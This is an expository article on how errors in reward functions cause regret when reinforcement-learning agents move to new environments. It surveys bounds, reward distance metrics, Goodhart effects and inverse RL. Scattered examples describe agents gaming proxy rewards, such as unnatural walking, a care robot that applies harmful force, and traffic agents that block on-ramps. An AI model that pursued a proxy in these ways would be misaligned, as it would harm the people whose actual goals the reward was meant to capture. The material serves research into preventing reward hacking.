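# Regret from reward-design errors when an objective is carried into new environments

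## What regret measures and where reward errors come from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The designer defines the reward so that maximizing it amounts to doing the job she has in mind. She generally does this by watching the agent in a few situations and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right. The agent then operates in situations she never checked. If something matters there that the reward leaves out, the agent keeps collecting reward while doing the job badly. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved, scored by what the designer actually wanted.

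The true reward is the reward function that scores behaviour as the designer wants, whether or not she can write it down. The proxy reward is the reward function the agent has, which the designer wrote or the agent learned from data, and it may differ from the true reward. A training environment is one the designer considered while writing the proxy, or one in which the agent learned it. A test environment is one the agent encounters afterwards, where nobody has checked the proxy.

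### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook gives the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, a search begun on a low battery may leave it low or drain it completely. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

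A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return is their sum, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. At γ = 0.99, the same rewards add up to 100. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. "Environment" will mean everything in this setup except the reward, since we are studying what happens when a designer carries one reward function from one environment to another.

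Much of the work on reward design uses a simple form of reward, a weighted sum of measured features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w the list of weights, the reward is w · φ(s), each feature times its weight, added up. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the expected sum, and the value of a policy π becomes

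V(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) is the policy's feature counts, the (discounted) expected totals of each feature along the path it takes. The environment and the policy fix the feature counts, and the reward enters only through the weights. It follows that the difference in value between two policies is w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)), so any feature on which they have equal counts drops out of the comparison, however wrong its weight may be. Choosing the weights is the hard part. Abbeel and Ng, who could both drive, did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well.

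### The formula for regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the standard definition. With V(π; E) for the value of policy π in environment E under the true reward,

regret(π; E) = max V(π′; E) − V(π; E)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the agent does as well as anything could.

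Both values in the formula use the true reward. An agent that optimises its proxy perfectly has no shortfall by the proxy's score in any environment, so that score cannot reveal the loss. The maximum is calculated separately for each environment. If every flight on sale costs 500 dollars, an agent that buys the best one has no regret, even though its return is terrible.

Researchers commonly average regret over many environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), for instance, treats regret as a function of the proxy weights, the true weights and the environment, and averages it over the environments where the robot will be deployed. The average is convenient but can hide how regret is distributed. An average of 0.5 could come from a regret of 0.5 in every environment, or from a regret of 50 in one environment out of a hundred and none in the rest.

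Regret has the units of the true reward, so multiplying the true reward by ten multiplies regret by ten without changing behaviour. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 for their theorems. Adding a constant to the reward on every step of an endless task raises the value of every policy equally, so the differences between values, and therefore regret, stay the same.

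The formula does not distinguish regret caused by a bad reward from regret caused by bad planning. An agent with the true reward will still have regret if it is poor at finding good policies. To isolate the reward's share, we can assume a literal agent, which optimises the proxy as if it were the true reward, and that it makes no mistakes in doing so. Any remaining regret is then due to the proxy.

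### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a problem with a definite answer. They had evolution in mind. Their framework has a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life, a range of environments, a set of rewards the agent might have, and an agent that learns from whichever reward it gets. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, restate this as a reward design problem with four parts:

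- a true reward;
- an environment, without any reward attached;
- a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each course of behaviour for a given proxy and environment.

The designer's task is to pick the proxy that makes the agent's behaviour in that environment score highest under the true reward.

The proxy need not resemble the true reward, and Singh and colleagues found that often it should not. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a 0.04 penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat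 the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

A reward that differs from the designer's own can help because the agent is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that hunts worms in three corridors and plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Besides the reward for eating, they offered a bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently. The bonus helped greatly at moderate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the reward for eating alone produced the best behaviour. In a second version, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on it. With the designer's own reward, it ate fewer than one worm in 100,000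 steps, less than a bird moving at random. The best reward raised this to 0.0745 worms per step, against 0.1153 for an agent without the limitation. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the advantage of a different reward disappears as the agent's limits do. Their evidence comes from small simulated worlds, but the logic is hard to fault, because no other reward can improve an agent that already finds the best policy for the true reward.

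This is in tension with the usual advice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding only the end the designer wants, because a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may take them and lose the game. Both positions have merit, because an added reward or penalty that helps a limited agent in one environment can become an error in another. The thirst penalty works because thirst prevents eating in every environment Singh and colleagues used. If a thirsty agent could still eat, the same penalty would send it on useless trips to the water.

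In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version of the reward design problem, the proxy differs from the true reward because the designer makes mistakes, and the agent is used in an environment other than the one she designed the proxy for. The proxy can be a good solution to the problem as she posed it and still cause regret, because that problem includes only the training environment. Their remedy, inverse reward design, has the agent infer what she probably meant from the reward she wrote.

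### Booking a flight

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a flight-booking assistant. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a stop and 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. Her true reward for a flight is therefore minus its price, minus 5 if it has a stop, and minus 3 if it is overnight. The menus of flights below are adapted from this example.

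In training, the assistant chooses between two daytime flights, one at 6 dollars with a stop and one at 7 dollars without. Alice first writes a proxy that counts only price. The assistant buys the 6-dollar flight, which is worth −11 to her, while the other is worth −7, so regret is 4. She sees the mistake and adds a weight of −5 for stops. The assistant then buys the non-stop flight, regret is 0, and she considers the proxy finished. She has not thought about night flights, because the assistant never bought one.

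The test menu has two non-stop flights, a night flight at 6 dollars and a day flight at 8.

| Environment | Flight | Proxy score | True score, night penalty 3 | True score, night penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 dollars, one stop, day | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| Training | 7 dollars, non-stop, day | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Test | 6 dollars, non-stop, night | −6 | −9 | −36 |
| Test | 8 dollars, non-stop, day | −8 | −8 | −8 |

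The proxy scores the night flight at −6 and the alternative at −8, so the assistant buys the night flight. The night flight's true value is −9, so the regret is −8 − (−9) = 1. If Alice hates night flights and would pay 30 dollars to avoid one, the assistant makes the same purchase and the regret is −8 − (−36) = 28. The training rows are identical in the two cases. Alice could not have learned which case she was in by watching the assistant choose between the two training flights, because neither flies at night and the penalty therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

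The night flight on this test menu saves 2 dollars in fare, so the regret is the night penalty minus 2 dollars, or zero if the penalty is smaller than that. The error in the reward has a fixed size, 3 or 30 dollars, but the regret it causes depends on what the environment offers. If the day flight cost 10 dollars, an Alice with a 3-dollar penalty should take the night flight, so the faulty proxy would cause no regret. If the menu had no night flights, even omitting the 30-dollar penalty would be harmless.

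The example has a single decision, so it involves no discounting or transition dynamics. In a longer task, the feature counts of a whole policy replace one flight's price, stops and hours, and the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

### Three sources of loss

Alice's assistant could end up on the night flight in three different ways, and the remedy differs for each.

She may have written the wrong reward, as in the example. Like her, practitioners adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards, and all eight had used a weighted sum and revised it by trial and error. Language models now do much of this work. In the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the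 model revises the code based on the results. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients.

High scores in that comparison did not guarantee good behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training. A simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

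The assistant can also infer the reward from Alice's past choices instead of using a written one. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies two difficulties with it. The first is ambiguity, since many rewards usually explain the same behaviour. If Alice picks the 7-dollar non-stop flight over the 6-dollar flight with a stop, the assistant can conclude only that avoiding a stop is worth more than 1 dollar to her. Her choice is consistent with any night penalty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes the same weakness in written rewards, since several may produce optimal behaviour in the training environments when only some do well in the test environments. The second difficulty is that the assistant must assume how Alice's choices relate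 to her wishes, for instance that she always picks the best flight, or that she picks better flights more often than worse ones. People are more complicated than that, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward even with plenty of data.

Finally, training can go wrong even when the reward is right. Suppose Alice remembers to include the night penalty but trains the assistant on menus where night flights hardly ever appear. A policy that looks only at price and stops will earn nearly the highest possible reward on those menus, so training does little to discourage it. The assistant can then learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem on the assumption that the training reward is reliable even in the rare situations that would expose the mistake. Under that assumption, Alice doesn't need to correct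 the reward, but she can change the training by including more night flights in the menus.

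## How much regret an error in the reward can cause

Suppose the proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than e on any step. The errors can accumulate over a task, but discounting limits their sum to e + γe + γ²e + …, which equals e/(1 − γ). The value of any policy under the proxy is therefore within e/(1 − γ) of its true value.

This limits the regret of a literal agent. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy. The proxy value of π* is too low by at most e/(1 − γ), and that of π̂ is too high by at most the same amount. The agent picks π̂ because its proxy value is at least as high as that of π*, so its true value can fall short by no more than the two errors combined:

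regret ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, regret can be as high as 2. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever. The true reward per step is 0.51 in one room and 0.49 in the other, but the proxy gives 0.50 in both. The agent may choose the worse room, losing 0.02 on every step and 2 in total after discounting, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. At γ = 0.999, the same error allows a regret of 20.

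The derivation doesn't involve the transition dynamics, so the bound holds in any environment where the error stays below e, including in states nobody checked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is based on total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated in ordinary driving. When the cars optimised average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

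### A bound for weighted features

A more informative bound is available when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the proxy weights, and let μ* and μ̂ be the feature counts of π* and π̂. The regret is w · (μ* − μ̂). Since the agent chose π̂, we know that ŵ · (μ* − μ̂) is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the regret can only give a larger number:

regret ≤ (w − ŵ) · (μ* − μ̂)

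The bound on regret multiplies each error in a weight by the difference in how often the two policies meet that feature. For example, a delivery robot's true reward might be −1 for each metre it travels and −10 for each flower bed it crosses, while its proxy leaves out the flower beds. In a garden where every route crosses exactly one bed, the counts are equal and the missing penalty causes no regret. In another garden, a 20-metre path avoids the beds and a 12-metre shortcut crosses three of them. The robot takes the shortcut, and the bound is 10 × 3 = 30. The actual regret is 22, because the shortcut scores −42 under the true reward and the path scores −20. The difference of 8 between the bound and the regret comes from the 8 metres the shortcut saves, which is also how much higher the shortcut scores than the path under the proxy. The missing night penalty in the flight-booking example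 works in the same way.

The formula is more useful for explaining a loss than for predicting one. We need the true weights to calculate μ*, and the designer uses a proxy because she cannot write those weights down.

### Changes that do no harm

Some changes to a reward leave the best policies the same in every environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another, now called potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

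γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. In an endless task, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount.

Consider a corridor with cells A and B and a goal G. The agent starts at A and earns 10 for reaching G, which ends the task, and γ = 0.9. The designer wants to encourage progress, so she sets Φ(B) = 3 and the other potentials to 0. Moving from A to B now earns 2.7, while leaving B in either direction costs 3. Compare this with a careless bonus that pays 2.7 for moving from A to B and charges nothing for going back:

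| Behaviour | Original return | With potential shaping | With the careless bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B to G | 9 | 9 | 11.7 |
| Go back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 0 | 14.2 |

With the careless bonus, the agent never reaches the goal and its regret is 9. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that no other change to the reward is sure to avoid suboptimal policies unless we assume more about the environment.

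These results show a weakness in the uniform bound. Doubling every reward or adding a large potential can make e very large without causing any regret. Conversely, a reward that is always between 0 and 0.001 is numerically very close to its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. A good measure of distance between rewards should be zero for harmless changes and large for a reversal.

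### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed such a measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The calculation has three steps.

1. Remove any shaping. Replace R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for the move from s and the average reward for all moves from s equally, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s′ does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes constants.
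2. Normalise. Divide each reward by its typical size (its root mean square) over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. This removes differences of scale.
3. Compare. Take half the root-mean-square difference between the results. This equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after step 1.

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. The random states used to calculate it need not be reachable from one another, so the calculation can include transitions that are impossible in training but might occur in a test environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid. The rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so an agent trained under that condition would behave the same with either. When the agent might slip, one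 of the rewards favours a detour away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

For agents that optimise perfectly, the distance also limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures the quality of the coverage, in that no transition is ever more than K times as likely under either of the two optimal policies as in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions that is 40,000, and at γ = 0.99 the bound becomes 64 million times ‖R‖ times D. This is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee, but it does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even under transition dynamics the agent never trained on, provided the coverage is adequate.

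The distance worked much better in experiments than we would expect from this number. Gleave and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in a maze, then trained new agents on the same rewards after moving the wall. Two rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward led to returns of −6.3 and −5.0 in the new maze, about as good as the −6.6 from training on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

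The measured distance depends on the choice of transitions, though. They also built a deliberately deceptive reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with transitions from random exploration and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert. With transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which visited the remote spot, the distance was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the original maze, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

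Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the averages in the first step of EPIC can be badly wrong if the data contain rewards only for transitions that happened. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to compensate. In their experiments, it worked better than EPIC for identifying which rewards came from the same agent.

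### STARC metrics

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the EPIC bound measures the wrong kind of regret. They argue that the agent's loss should be measured relative to the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can get in that environment. The EPIC bound instead scales with ‖R‖, which can be huge even when that difference is small. Suppose two rewards assign the same very large values to transitions that never occur in the environment, but disagree on the small values the agent can influence. The large values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is tiny, but an agent that follows the wrong reward may still get the worst possible return.

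EPIC also has no matching lower bound, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, so a large EPIC distance does not prove that a proxy is bad. For example, suppose an action leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. One reward gives 4 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y, and another gives 2 for either. The action is worth 2 on average under both, so the rewards rank all policies identically in this environment, yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can have a lower bound that holds in arbitrary environments. If each next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on the state, all policies do equally well and regret is zero for any proxy.

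STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics avoid both problems by measuring distance within a specified environment. They follow the same outline as EPIC, but the first step removes differences like the one between the two room rewards as well as potential shaping. One method is to pick any fixed policy π, calculate its value V^π(s) from each state s, and replace the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

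where S′ now follows the environment's own transition dynamics. The remaining steps are to divide by a measure of size and take a distance. Several choices are possible for each, so STARC is a family of metrics.

Let d be the STARC distance between the true reward and the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove two results, in which U and L are positive constants for the environment and the metric:

- if one policy scores at least as high as another under the proxy, switching to it loses at most U × d × (what is at stake) in true reward;
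- for some pair of policies, a switch that doesn't lower the proxy score loses at least L × d × (what is at stake).

A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for every such switch to be nearly harmless. Any other metric with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so little improvement is possible on this criterion. But the criterion is strict, because the lower bound concerns some pair of policies, and a literal agent might never choose the bad one. If the designer ranks three destinations A, B, C and the proxy ranks them A, C, B, the distance is positive, but an agent that can reach A will go there and have no regret.

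In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric correlated at 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be noisy. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, although their estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to the amount of computation needed to calculate value functions, since comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid it.

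For our purposes, the greater drawback is that STARC distance depends on the transition dynamics. If a new environment always leads to room X, one of the room rewards gives 4 and the other gives 2, and the same action may no longer be optimal under both, even though their STARC distance was zero in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation, because one can calculate the distance with the new environment's dynamics, and samples are enough to do so. That is reasonable for someone who can test the agent there first, but it doesn't help a designer who has not anticipated the environment.

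### Why harder optimisation can lower the true reward

So far we have assumed that the agent optimises its proxy perfectly. An agent that stops training early may do better on the true reward. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this happens.

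They treat each state-action pair as a separate feature. The feature counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, and the rewards are the weights. If we plot the counts of every possible policy as points, they fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Each reward is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid.

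A two-dimensional version shows what goes wrong. An agent has six hours to answer questions. Easy ones take one hour each and hard ones take two. The designer values only answers to hard questions, but the proxy counts all answers. Training starts with no answers and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Easy answers | Hard answers | Proxy score | True score | Regret |
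|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The six hours are full | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fully optimised | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

At first, the agent adds easy and hard answers at the same rate, and the true score rises. Once all the hours are used, it can answer more questions only by replacing a hard one with two easy ones. Geometrically, the path has hit an edge and must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but lowers the true score.

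The same thing happens in larger problems. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the first stretch of the path always raises the true reward. Each time the path hits a new face, it turns and the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. This makes it easier for the true reward to fall, so the danger grows with optimisation. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely.

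To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That frequency may not apply to proxies written by people, whose mistakes are far from random.

### When to stop

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step on which

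(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy)

Above this threshold, no possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy is falling, but below it at least one is. In the question-answering example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training when the hours are full, with a regret of 1 rather than 3.

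Stopping can also be a mistake. If the designer valued only easy questions, the angle would again be 45 degrees and the rule would stop at the same point, with two easy answers. Further training would have raised the number to six. Karwowski and colleagues limit this loss for rewards of size 1:

regret ≤ (diameter of the solid) − (distance from the start) × cos θ

In the example, the right-hand side is 4.7. The actual regret is 4 if the designer values easy questions and 1 if she values hard ones.

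In the random environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. The rule only protects against such falls if θ is large enough; if the designer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use is a STARC metric, so it too depends on the transition dynamics, and an angle measured in training may not hold in a new environment.

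Another line of work explains the fall statistically, without any environment. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the true score as the proxy score plus an error, and studies how the average true score changes as we accept only options with higher and higher proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further selection first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more likely relative to extreme true scores.

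### Guarantees relative to a familiar policy

Much of the later work drops the search for a limit on the error in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They then ask how much a new policy is sure to improve on the base. Let G be its gain in proxy value, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let χ² measure how far it strays from the base. To calculate χ², divide the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract one. Then

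true gain ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, there is no guarantee at all.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over every true reward with that correlation, which gives

true gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

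For example, a policy might gain one standard deviation under the proxy when r = 0.8. If χ² is 1.25, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of 0.41, and Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.5. If χ² is 4, both lower bounds are negative, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. Neither formula limits regret, because the base policy may be far from the best.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward and penalised them for straying from a base policy. Without the penalty, the policies did far worse than the base policy in every environment. With a χ² penalty on states and actions, they closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward in traffic control, 86% in simulated insulin dosing, but only 11% in simulated pandemic restrictions. These figures are for the best penalty strength, and Liu and colleagues point out that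 choosing it by true reward is impossible in practice.

Liu and colleagues instead train agents to maximise their worst-case formula, and these agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. A version for weighted features considers only true rewards built from known features. This makes it less cautious, but its performance declined when the true reward included features missing from training. Both versions require a value for r, which is hard to know when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

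### Limits on what any method can achieve

More information can reduce the error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a bound on the expected regret of a procedure that corrects a proxy using comparisons between pairs of trajectories. But data cannot remove every error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learning method, there is some true reward that forces a regret of the order of

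√(Cε) + R_max × √(C log|F| / N)

with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. N is the amount of data, |F| the number of rewards the learner can choose from and R_max the largest reward. C measures how poorly the data cover the behaviour that matters, and ε is the approximation error, which remains because none of the available rewards is exactly right. More data shrink the second term but leave √(Cε) untouched. Because of the square root, the approximation error must fall to a quarter to halve that part of the regret.

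Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) ask how much information a proxy reward must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to optimise. In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment, and the agent then optimises it with full knowledge of the environment. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, which is set no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy. An uninformed policy is one chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Such a policy achieves nothing useful but does little harm. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and stays down.

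To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × KL

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the safety threshold with the result of optimising a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes, and grows as that result gets worse. The 1/p is there because one safe outcome is not enough. It may be unattainable in the environment the agent encounters, so the proxy must identify many alternatives.

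How alarming this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, if the threshold is 0.5, the value of optimising an unrelated reward is 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for variation), and p is one in a million. Marklund and colleagues consider much more extreme values. They suggest that specifying one outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

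They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can communicate, an agent can do better than the best uninformed policy by optimising some proxy within that limit to the right level, as long as the best uninformed policies don't all turn out equally well. This fits the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues found, but the theorem, unlike their stopping rule, gives no way to find the right level.

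## When a reward inferred in one environment remains right in another

An agent that infers its proxy reward from someone's behaviour has evidence about only the parts of the true reward that affected that behaviour. Whether the inferred reward also works in a test environment depends on what that evidence did not determine about the true reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the agent observes, acts when she has a given reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common ones:

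- Optimality: the demonstrator always takes one of the best actions.
- Boltzmann rationality: she takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The larger β is, the fewer mistakes she makes.
- Maximal causal entropy: she maximises her return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight α that sets the size of the bonus.

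### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so under the optimality model it explains anything the demonstrator does. Because finding one reward that fits is therefore trivial, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) try to recover the whole set of them in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*

The two noisier models exclude the zero reward unless the demonstrator acts completely at random. Skalse and Abate prove that, under either model, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution, or both. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The two room rewards in the discussion of STARC differ by redistribution.

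Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the training environment. With enough data and a correct behaviour model, an agent that optimises the inferred reward will have no regret there. The optimality model leaves more of the reward undetermined. If Alice always buys the best of five flights, we can't tell from her choices how she ranks the other four.

### The same behaviour, then opposite actions

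Skalse and Abate use a robot on a slippery grid to show how this ambiguity can become harmful. When the robot tries to move right, it lands in the cell to the right, the one up and to the right, or the one down and to the right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way, and the grid wraps around at the edges. The reward depends on where the robot lands relative to where it was. This table gives one possible set of values for their example.

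| Where the robot lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards, which for reward B is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and the other two actions earn 0. A demonstrator would therefore behave identically with either reward, so no amount of data from this grid would be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

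Now suppose the floor dries and the robot always lands where it aims. Reward A makes it go right forever and reward B makes it go left forever. If A is the true reward but the agent has inferred B, its return at γ = 0.9 is −10, while the best possible return is 10. The regret is 20, the largest any policy could have in this environment.

### What one environment cannot guarantee

The example is an instance of a general result that Skalse and Abate prove. The result applies to any behaviour model that redistribution does not affect, including all three standard ones, and to any two environments whose transition dynamics differ, even in a single state. Whatever behaviour the agent observes in the first environment, some rewards that fit it are as far apart in the second as the STARC distance allows.

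It may seem odd that this holds even when the dynamics are almost the same. To see why, consider an action that leads to room X with probability p and otherwise to room Y. Add c(1 − p) to the reward for reaching X and subtract cp from the reward for reaching Y. The two changes cancel on average, so behaviour stays the same. If the probability of reaching X then changes to p′, the action's average reward changes by

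c(p′ − p)

With p = 0.50, p′ = 0.51 and c = 1,000, the action gains 10. Since c can be as large as we like, this term can outweigh everything else in the reward.

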